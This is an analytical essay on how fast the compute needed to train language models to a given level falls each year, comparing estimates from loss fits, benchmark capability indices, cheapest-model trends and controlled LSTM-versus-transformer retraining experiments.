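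Suppose two developers each release a model every year, and one always uses 16 times as much compute as the other. Each year, both use 4 times as much compute as the year before and make their methods twice as efficient, so their effective compute grows eightfold. An analyst who sees only compute, dates and losses assumes that the difference in loss between the two developers' models in any one year comes from the 16-fold difference in compute.

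| Methods of the developer with the larger budget | True gap in effective compute within a year | Estimated yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 16× | 2× |
| Twice as good | 32× | 1.3× |
| Half as good | 8× | 4× |

In the last row, four doublings of compute appear to bring only three doublings' worth of improvement, so each doubling looks three-quarters as useful as it is. From one year to the next, performance improves by three doublings' worth. The analyst attributes 1.5 of these to the fourfold growth in compute and the other 1.5 to methods. At three-quarters each, it would take two doublings of compute to match the contribution from methods, so the analyst reports a factor of 4. In the middle row, compute looks more useful than it is, so the analyst attributes too little of the improvement to methods.

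Both patterns are plausible. A company with a large dataset may also have the best engineers, which would make the estimated rate too low. But a company with better methods may need less data to stay ahead of its competitors, which would make the estimate too high. Whitfill proves, for a simplified formula with data as the only input, that under mild conditions the bias has the opposite sign to the correlation between budget and quality. He thinks the sign of that correlation is hard to know.

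To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated losses for the dataset sizes and dates in Ho and colleagues' data, with effective data truly growing at 45 per cent a year, a doubling time of 18 months. The average estimate was 16.5 per cent (doubling in about 50 months) when the correlation between quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent (about 9 months) when it was −0.5. The 9-month figure is close to what Ho and colleagues found for data, so a true rate half as fast as theirs could have produced their result. Whitfill cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much he let quality vary between developers.

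### Could the rate be nine times too high?

Epoch AI notes in its essay on the drivers of AI progress that this bias could make the estimates too high or too low, but the only figure it gives is that progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. That figure comes from a separate comparison in Whitfill's note. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The growth rate is the time coefficient divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times larger would make the rate nine times smaller. Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

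The missing floor is one such reason, but it doesn't distort the rate in the same way. If the reducible loss is a fifth of the total, cutting it by 10 per cent lowers the total by only 2 per cent, whether the cut comes from more data or from better methods. Fitting the total loss shrinks the exponent and the time coefficient by about the same factor, so their ratio hardly changes.

A ninefold error is also hard to reconcile with the evidence on individual innovations. It would mean a doubling time of over six years and total progress from 2014 to 2023 of only about a factor of 2.7. The Chinchilla split alone accounts for a factor of 2 to 4 at large budgets, and translation methods improved 61-fold in three years. An error of a factor of 2 in either direction, as in the simulation, is more plausible.

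To avoid the problem, Whitfill suggests running experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the methods. Observational data could also work if analysts found something that changes developers' budgets without affecting the quality of their methods.

He also found an error in the code behind Ho and colleagues' estimate, though Epoch AI says it did not change the numbers very much. Epoch AI's central estimate is still that required compute falls threefold per year, but its 95 per cent interval, recalculated with updated data, now runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. At the lower end, effective compute doubles about every 20 months, and at the upper end, every two months. The interval covers only the uncertainty from fitting a limited set of models. More data of the same kind would narrow it, but would not remove a bias from developers choosing their budgets to suit their methods.

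## Estimating efficiency progress from benchmark scores

The estimate that required compute falls threefold each year is based on losses on public test texts, and its data end in 2023. Analysts have to use benchmark scores to follow progress into the period of reasoning models. A single benchmark covers too little time, because weak models all score near chance on a hard test and strong ones all score near 100 per cent on an easy one. Two studies from late 2025 therefore measure ability with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

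### Two capability indices

Ho and colleagues built the first index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope is high if its questions are about equally hard and low if it mixes easy and hard ones. A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

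Two models can then be compared even if they share no test, as long as other models link them. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Newer | not taken | 50% | 3 |

The scores on the easy test put the older model's capability at 1 and the middle model's at 2. The middle model scores 27 per cent on the hard test, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 3. The newer model scores 50 per cent on the hard test, so its capability is also 3.

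Ho and colleagues fitted a capability scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and dropped any model with fewer than four scores. They set its zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improve by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so it doesn't build in any assumption about progress.

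Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *Methodology*, the index now also estimates the uncertainty of each score. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These numbers are arbitrary, but a ten-point gain should mean the same anywhere on the scale.

The index is fairly robust in tests. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks, the yearly improvement mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. They also compared benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that none of them report, to check whether developers had trained for the reported ones. Models did 0.12 units better on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily be chance. It is still large enough to matter, because 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute by the study's own conversion.

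A single index can't fully describe every model's abilities. Claude models score higher than the index predicts on a software benchmark and lower on one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models score higher than predicted on the photograph benchmark.

The other index comes from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and is a weighted average of test scores. The version Scher used averaged ten tests, including science questions, competition mathematics, programming and tasks in which the model operates a computer terminal. An average is easier to understand than a fitted capability, but equal gains in the score may not be equally hard to achieve, and the scale changes whenever the company replaces a test.

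### From capability to compute

To turn capability into compute, Ho and colleagues assume a straight line:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b.

The slope k is the gain from more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Find k from families of models that a developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes.
2. Use that k to calculate b for every model with a known training compute.
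3. Measure how fast b rises among the most capable models. If it rises by Δb a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k) a year.

Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta with four models each. Their k values differ a good deal but average 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.39 units. With Δb at 0.297, the yearly factor is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

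| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

The result is so sensitive because k enters twice. A lower k means that growth in compute explains less of the yearly improvement, so b has to rise faster. It also means that each unit of b is worth more compute. If capability rises by S units a year and frontier compute grows by a factor of G, the two effects combine into

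yearly fall in compute = e^(S/k)/G.

S = 0.6 and G = 6 roughly fit the table's three rows. With those values, lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 multiplies the estimated rate by about seven.

The estimated rate of efficiency progress is nearly as sensitive to S, the yearly growth in capability. Ho and colleagues found signs that this growth almost doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. With k at 0.168 and compute growing sixfold a year throughout, efficiency progress would have jumped from 1.4× to 10× a year. Their method for detecting such accelerations isn't very reliable, however, and it wrongly detected one in 38 per cent of simulated datasets that had none. Some of the faster growth also came from longer answers rather than better training. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are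 getting bigger and reasoning at greater length.

### How overtraining affects the slope

Ho and colleagues overestimate k because they use raw training compute to find it. Meta trained the small and large models of a family on about the same amount of text, so the small ones are heavily overtrained and the large ones much less so. The small models used far more compute than they needed to reach their loss, which makes the compute gap between small and large models look narrower than it is.

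The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 were each trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model took 8.75 times as much compute. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, the larger model has a reducible loss of 0.113, which a compute-optimal model would reach with 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 28 times the 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP a compute-optimal model would need to match the smaller one. The original unrounded coefficients give a ratio of 20.

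If capability rises with the logarithm of optimally used compute, the same gain in capability is spread over a factor of 28 instead of 8.75, and k falls by about a third (ln 8.75/ln 28 = 0.65). The next table applies this correction to the smallest and largest models of two families. The adjusted figures are calculated from the paper's values of k, the corrected coefficients, and the formula above with S = 0.6 and G = 6, and do not appear in the paper itself.

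| | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of actual compute | 10 | 53 |
| Ratio of compute-optimal equivalents | 18 | about 270 |
| Published k | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Adjusted k | 0.16 | 0.085 |
| Published yearly rate | 4× | 20× |
| Adjusted yearly rate | about 7× | about 200× |

Overtraining therefore biases the published rate downwards. If LLaMA's k is left unchanged, the average k across the three families falls from 0.168 to 0.14, and the central estimate rises from 6× to about 12× a year. With the original coefficients, the estimate would rise only to about 8× a year.

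A rate of 200× a year isn't believable, so something else must be wrong with Llama 3.1's slope. Ho and colleagues were already suspicious of it because it was much lower than the other two and they couldn't find a reason. Undisclosed distillation of the small models would lower k, though they knew of none. Overtraining can't be the explanation, since it raises k.

The correction also assumes that benchmark scores follow the loss. If heavy overtraining makes a model harder to fine-tune, or leaves it weak on factual questions, the small models would be less capable than their loss implies. The family slope would then be too steep for a second reason, and the true rate would be even higher.

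### Other estimates from the same data

Ho and colleagues tried several alternatives, and the answers run from below 3× to 20× even before the widest intervals.

Fitting a single line to all the models with known compute gives a k of 0.22 and a yearly rate of 2.7× (interval 1.1 to 6.5×). This k is almost certainly too high, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes the effect of both to compute. Adding the release date to the regression is meant to separate the two, and this change largely accounts for the increase in the estimated rate to 20× (7 to 40×). But compute and date rise together so closely that the data provide little basis for separating their effects.

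The estimated rate also depends on which models are tracked. The 6× estimate follows the most capable models at each date. Following the models with the highest b, which got the most capability from their compute, gives a rate of 9×, with estimates from 3× to 40×. Errors in the compute figures push this second rate up, as they do in any search for the most efficient models.

The simplest alternative does not use k. The team took a band of capability 0.3 units wide, selected the first model in it and each later one that used less compute than any before it, and fitted a line to these models. Ten bands gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The bands overlap, so these aren't ten separate measurements. The two highest rates, 400× and 300×, come from the bands 1.2 to 1.5 and 1.3 to 1.6, which share two-thirds of their range.

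The team also estimated how much capability rose each year at fixed compute. The median increase was 0.4 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 1.6. With k at 0.168, a 0.4-unit increase is equivalent to using about 11 times as much compute. The team had hoped to compare the increase at small and large compute budgets to see whether progress depends on scale, but there were too few models.

### The cheapest model at each score

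Scher's analysis for MIRI, published in December 2025, mainly uses this simpler method, with thresholds on Artificial Analysis's index instead of bands. He objected that the more elaborate estimate uses 12 models from three families, fewer than the simpler method uses.

The table shows the nine thresholds he gave weight to. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates he got when he removed one of the models on the trend line and refitted the line.

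| Score | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute | Range with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |

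Three higher thresholds, with only two models each, gave 2×, 11× and 6×. The median of all twelve is 16×. Scher calculated the mean by averaging the logarithms, with more weight on thresholds he trusted, and got 57×, or roughly 60×. Without the threshold of 45, the mean would be about 25×.

Scher concluded from the last column that single models were not the main reason for the high rates, because the low end of the range is usually still high (8× or more in eight of the nine rows). But removing one model at a time can only reveal an isolated bad figure, not a problem that all recent small models share.

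The index may well understate the capability of older models relative to recent ones. EXAONE 4.0, with 1.2 billion parameters, is one of the points on the line for a score of 25, while GPT-4 scores only 21.5, though few people would call EXAONE the more capable model. The index includes many tasks that nobody trained for in 2023, such as using software tools over many steps, and Scher acknowledges that this favours recent models. The thresholds also aren't independent, because a model that scores 45 counts towards every lower threshold too. Seven of the nine lines end on one of two dates in the summer and autumn of 2025.

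The lines for the lowest thresholds probably start too high, which makes the fall look too steep. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, but weaker models trained with less compute had probably passed the first few already. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 8.3 but has no compute estimate.

Differences between developers add to the effect of choosing the models that used the least compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides gains on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into those from compute, from methods that all developers share, and from the individual developer and model. Shared methods raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the whole period, or 11 on mathematics. On mathematics, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 186 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. Because the spread is so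 wide, the first low-compute model to reach a score may differ from its predecessor mainly because its developer is better or had concentrated on the subjects tested.

### Objections and replies

A commenter on Scher's post argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. Developers catching up with a model that wasted compute will always seem to make fast progress, and the commenter thought that case should be kept separate from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell to 44×. The commenter withdrew the claim but pointed out that dropping two models had still changed the mean noticeably.

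The critic also complained more broadly that a method can't be trusted if its answers range from 1.2× to billions. (The billions appear when Scher includes his least certain compute figures.) Scher replied that he didn't trust any particular number himself. Overall, he expected catch-up progress of 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×. His main point was that the old figure of 3×, which covers only pretraining, is too low for catch-up progress, and the critic agreed with this.

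Scher and the critic disagreed more about reasoning models. Scher at first saw reasoning training as ordinary progress, like the adoption of the transformer. The critic answered that training compute used to be a good measure of how much compute an ability requires, but isn't when a model reaches its score by using much more compute per question.

Another commenter noted that some of the older models' index scores were the company's estimates rather than test results. Scher repeated the analysis from July 2024 onwards, when most scores came from tests, and got a median of 17× and a mean of about 70×. This check is also useful because it removes GPT-4 as the starting point of four lines.

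### Pairs of models

Comparing two models avoids fitting a line, but the result depends on the choice of pair. Scher checked his trend against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model came seven and a half months later and used one-eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a fall of about 47× a year in the compute needed for the same score. Both models come from one developer and Scher calculated their compute himself, so errors in the estimates are less of a worry than usual. Even before the newer model was trained to reason, the two base models had very similar scores, so longer answers can't explain the whole gain.

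But Scher picked the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time. The newer one is also a mixture-of-experts model, which makes it hardly possible to adjust for overtraining. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, the elevenfold reduction in compute becomes more than a hundredfold if the loss formula includes only active parameters, and about threefold if it includes all parameters.

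Comparing models released too close together can greatly overstate the rate of efficiency progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and according to Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. Methods did not improve fivefold in that month, but the two companies had made different choices. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis which found that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

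A longer interval reduces this problem. In its February 2026 essay, Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI converts this gap into an efficiency gain of 2 to 5× a year, using the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. Over five years, that compounds to a gain of about 30 to 3,000×.

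Because compute is equal, only the scores need to be converted to compute, but this conversion has the same flaw as the single line through all models. OpenAI's methods improved from one model to the next, so the relation between score and compute overstates the effect of compute and understates the effect of methods. On the other hand, the newer model can reason before it answers and probably had much more practice with multiple-choice questions, which both make the gain look larger. It isn't clear which error is bigger.

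### Scher's forecast for September 2026

Scher made a testable prediction from his estimate. According to his data, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 65.9 on 29 September 2025. He predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model with a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic's forecast was 3 × 10²³, or about a thirteenth, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Their forecasts were close despite their argument, although the critic thought the measure would exaggerate true progress.

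Artificial Analysis changed the index before anyone could check. The version Scher used ended in December 2025, and VentureBeat reported that top scores dropped from 73 to 50 or below under the next one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that by late September 2026 only three of the ten original tests remained, one of them revised, and that they carried a quarter of the weight. A score of 65 therefore no longer represents the same level of performance. In June 2026, the best model scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

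The starting point is also doubtful. LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*, a page that republishes the company's results, lists the model's scores on the ten original tests, and their plain average is 57 rather than 65.9. A later retest or a mix-up between models with similar names could explain the difference. If 57 is right, the reference model had never reached the score in the forecast.

We can still ask how little compute a developer needed by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which is the question behind the forecast. LLMBase gives that model 25.4 on what appears to be a 2026 version of the index. Artificial Analysis reported in June 2026 that Cohere's North Mini Code, which has 3 billion active parameters, scored 27.6. If the two scores are on the same scale, a much smaller model had caught up within nine months.

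Whether Scher's central figure was right depends on how much text Cohere used. A budget of 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 3 billion active parameters on 10.6 trillion tokens. Training on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, would have taken 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the critic's figure. Cohere would have needed more than 100 trillion tokens to exceed the top of Scher's interval, which is very unlikely. The interval therefore probably contains the true value or lies above it, but this is not a demanding test because the interval spans a factor of 100.

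Larger models can't resolve this question. The programmer Simon Willison noted in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, about as high as models many times its size. That is far above DeepSeek's score, but a 27-billion-parameter model could have been trained on only 1.2 trillion tokens within Scher's central compute budget. A cleaner test would use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 144, according to Epoch AI's page for the model. The test would require finding the model that reached that score with the least training compute and estimating how much it used.

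### Published rates

The table lists the main estimates of the factor by which the required compute falls each year. Intervals are 95 per cent confidence intervals unless otherwise noted.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Interval | What it covers and adjusts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× | Separates compute, data and date |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), text loss | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pretraining only; separates size and data |
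| Ho and colleagues (2025), family slopes | 6× | 1–50× across families | Raw compute; leaves out known distilled models |
| The same study, regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× | Raw compute |
| The same study, cheapest model in each band | 10× (median) | 2–400× (full range) | Raw compute |
| Scher, cheapest model at each score | 16× (median), 57× (mean) | none given | Raw compute; includes distilled models |
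| Scher's overall expectation | 20× | 2–200× (80%, judgement) | Catch-up progress |
| Epoch AI, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2–5× | none given | Equal compute, one benchmark |
| Epoch AI essay, overall judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%, judgement) | All training compute, including post-training |

The essay's appendix adds a 3× estimate from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), with an interval from 2× to 40×. None of the index-based estimates adjusts for the split between model size and data. The estimates are also not independent, since Scher and the 2025 study both use Epoch AI's compute figures and so share any errors in them.

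The 10× estimate is the personal view of Anson Ho, who wrote the essay and led both of the Ho studies in the table. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his number might change from day to day. He believes in a rate of several times a year mainly because different methods all suggest one. Post-training is the main reason to estimate more than 3×. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the first reasoning models brought a gain of about 10× on some science and mathematics tests, and Anthropic has informally put post-training progress at 3× a year, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying Anthropic's figure by 3× for pretraining would give 9×.

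Ho finds his own figure hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, the newer methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs are not very different. He thinks better data accounts for much of the gain, and that some methods save more compute as budgets grow.

Newer work has not narrowed the range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four existing estimates, none based on a capability index. Three of them, for image classifiers, text loss and the price of answers, lie between 2.5× and 3.2× a year. The fourth comes from experiments that retrained old and new designs. It counts only the savings that are the same at every compute budget, which total a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or about 9 per cent a year.

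## Retraining old and new methods at several budgets

Training budgets grew as methods improved among published models, but a controlled experiment can separate the two effects. An experimenter trains an old and a new recipe on the same text at several budgets, tries several model sizes at each budget, and records the lowest loss each recipe reaches there. Each recipe then has its own curve of loss against compute. Comparing the compute at which the two curves reach a given loss gives the compute-equivalent gain at that loss.

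*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, treats the gain from new methods over old ones as a function of compute. If the gain depends on scale, comparing the methods at a single budget measures it only at that budget.

### Why one budget or one shared ratio can mislead

Suppose an old recipe needs 1.17 times as much compute as a new one when each is trained at its best ratio of tokens to parameters, which is 20 for the old recipe and 80 for the new one. Training both at 20 puts the new recipe off its optimum by a factor of 4. By the formula used earlier for overtrained models, it then needs about 17 per cent more compute, which cancels the whole gain. Training both at 80 would instead penalise the old recipe and roughly double the apparent percentage gain.

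Comparing methods at a single budget can be even more misleading, because curves with different slopes cross. Gundlach and colleagues fitted one line to transformers and another to LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. The two lines meet at roughly 10¹³ FLOP when extended to smaller budgets, so an experimenter with that budget would see no reason to switch to transformers.

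Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to sort innovations by whether their gains depend on compute. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and compared how many steps each version took to reach a given loss. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
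|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Attention is the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens. The two variants at the top make it cheaper, either by sharing some of its calculations or by skipping some of the earlier tokens. Both did better in the larger model, so Sanderson and colleagues call them compute-dependent. They call the other three compute-independent, although the combined gain from those three fell by almost half between the two sizes. (FlashAttention reorganises the same arithmetic to suit the chip. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes without saving any FLOP.)

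Two figures in the right-hand column are also hard to accept. At 110 million parameters, both attention variants reached a lower loss than the unmodified model. They must therefore have matched its final loss within the same number of steps, so their gains should be at least 1 by the team's own definition. Because every run had the same number of steps, the larger model also saw less than half as many tokens per parameter, so model size and the ratio of tokens to parameters changed together. A critic on the forum LessWrong, under *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, objected that these experiments provide no evidence about whether gains depend on compute. That seems right, since testing two sizes at a fixed number of steps can't settle the question.

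### Changing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with single changes to a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the gains were below a factor of 2:

- Applying normalisation before each attention step instead of after it gave 1.87×.
- AdamW, the usual optimiser, gave 1.67× over plain stochastic gradient descent.
- Rotary position encoding gave 1.44× over the encoding in the original transformer.
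- SwiGLU, a newer activation function, gave 1.17×.
- The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference.

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The team built a "Retro" transformer by reverting four of the modern transformer's parts at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. The prediction is about 2.7 times too high in both cases, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from those four parts.

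Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. An old component hurts a model more when the other parts were chosen to work without it. Multiplying the published gains from a list of innovations will therefore tend to exaggerate progress. The size of the exaggeration is less certain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted across model sizes. The gain from the four parts is 2.7× when measured from individual training runs, which is much closer to 3.55.

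### The transformer against the LSTM

The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, tuning learning rates separately for each design. Every run continued to 40 tokens per parameter, past the expected optimum. For each design, the team kept only the points with the lowest loss at each compute budget, so each could have its own best split between parameters and training tokens.

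They subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remaining (reducible) loss. The exponent for compute was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers therefore scale almost alike, and the post-2017 changes reduce the compute needed by about the same factor across the tested range. The LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

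The gain grows with compute because the two models' scaling exponents differ. If reducible loss falls as C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it grows as C^0.39 and is multiplied by about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

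The extrapolated gain is about 77× at 2017 budgets. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20 to 50× from the translation results in the original transformer paper, at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 60× gain from Ho and colleagues, who were quoting Hernandez and Brown's result for translation. Ho and colleagues' own estimate was only 7.2×. That estimate hardly changes with scale (6.6× at 10²² FLOP and 7.2× at 10²⁵), but their formula allows little growth because it lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage.

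### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, to compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023.

| Source | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan and colleagues' split | 352× |
| From that split to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Four later design changes and mixture-of-experts | 2.6× |
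| Total | 3,360× |

The first two rows make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the older estimate of 22,000×. Much of the commentary on the paper uses its first version, which extrapolated to the larger budgets of 2025. Epoch AI quotes a total of over 20,000× from that version, which appears to match the older estimate almost exactly. The latest version covers the same years as the older estimate, and its total no longer matches.

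Mixture-of-experts designs could close some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did not test them and used a constant 2× gain from the literature. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain rises with compute, with estimates of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree too much to rely on either, but using 7× would raise the total to about 11,800×, within a factor of 2 of the older estimate.

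The extrapolation is a bigger worry. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves are extended by a factor of more than 100,000. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than 25 per cent, but that error doesn't account for the possibility that the recipes were badly tuned or that the lines bend.

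Researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a better LSTM recipe may exist. As a precedent, the team cites plain stochastic gradient descent, which was long thought to be inherently worse than Adam for transformers until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues' much larger transformers also had an exponent of 0.154 by the team's account, far above 0.093. Some of that difference comes from the tokenizer and the text, but it still suggests that a slope measured below 30 million parameters may not hold for billions.

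The experiment may instead understate the advantage of transformers over recurrent networks. All the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may be better suited to long contexts.

### The gain from the Chinchilla split

The loss formula is enough to calculate the gain from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' split with Chinchilla's, without new training runs. At any budget, the gain is the adjustment factor for a model trained with the old split, calculated as for Gopher.

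Gundlach and colleagues calculate it with the published Chinchilla coefficients and their own reading of Kaplan and colleagues' rule:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27.

The last column of the next table repeats their calculation with the corrected coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under the old rule | Gain, published coefficients | Gain, corrected coefficients |
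|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 23 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ | 8 | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 10²¹ | 2.8 | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| 10²² | 1.0 | 3.4× | 2.2× |
| 10²³ | 0.3 | 7.3× | 3.9× |
| 10²⁴ | 0.1 | 18× | 7.8× |

Near 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules give the same split, so switching gains nothing. At larger budgets the old rule gives ever fewer tokens per parameter, while the best ratio stays near 20. Eventually nearly all the reducible loss under the old rule comes from too little text. Since D grows only as C^0.27 under that rule, the data term falls as about C^−0.10 with the corrected coefficients. The reducible loss at the best split falls faster, as C^−0.18, so the gain from switching keeps growing.

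At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the published coefficients give 3.7× and the corrected ones 2.4×. Using the version of the old rule that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, which prescribes somewhat smaller models, lowers the corrected figure to 1.5×. The total of 3,360× doesn't change, because Gundlach and colleagues measured LSTMs against transformers that already split compute well between model size and data, then divided the gain between the transformer and the split. A smaller factor for the split therefore means a larger one for the transformer.

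Developers also probably didn't follow the old rule so literally. Ho and colleagues put the gain at 1.75× for models at the scale of GPT-2 and 4× for those at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. PaLM had 1.44 tokens per parameter, while extending the rule to its budget gives less than 0.1. If we put PaLM's actual size and data into the formula, the gain from a better split is 3.6× with the published coefficients and 1.7× with the corrected ones. For GPT-3, the gains are 3.0× and 1.6×. The gain from the Chinchilla result for the largest models of its day is therefore better estimated at a little under a factor of 2, about half of what Ho and colleagues calculated.

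### How the reference changes the rate

When a method's efficiency gain grows with scale, it can look like steady progress even after methods have stopped improving. Suppose developers adopt a new method before 2020 and never improve it, but raise their compute budgets tenfold each year. The method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10²¹ FLOP and by a factor of 40 at 10²³ FLOP, so the gain grows as budgets rise.

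| Reference | Gain in 2020, at 10²¹ FLOP | Gain in 2022, at 10²³ FLOP | Apparent progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10× | 40× | 2× |
| New method | 1× | 1× | none |

The choice of budget matters as much as the choice of reference. An analyst who compares the two methods at 10²¹ FLOP in both years gets 10× each time, and so also finds no progress.

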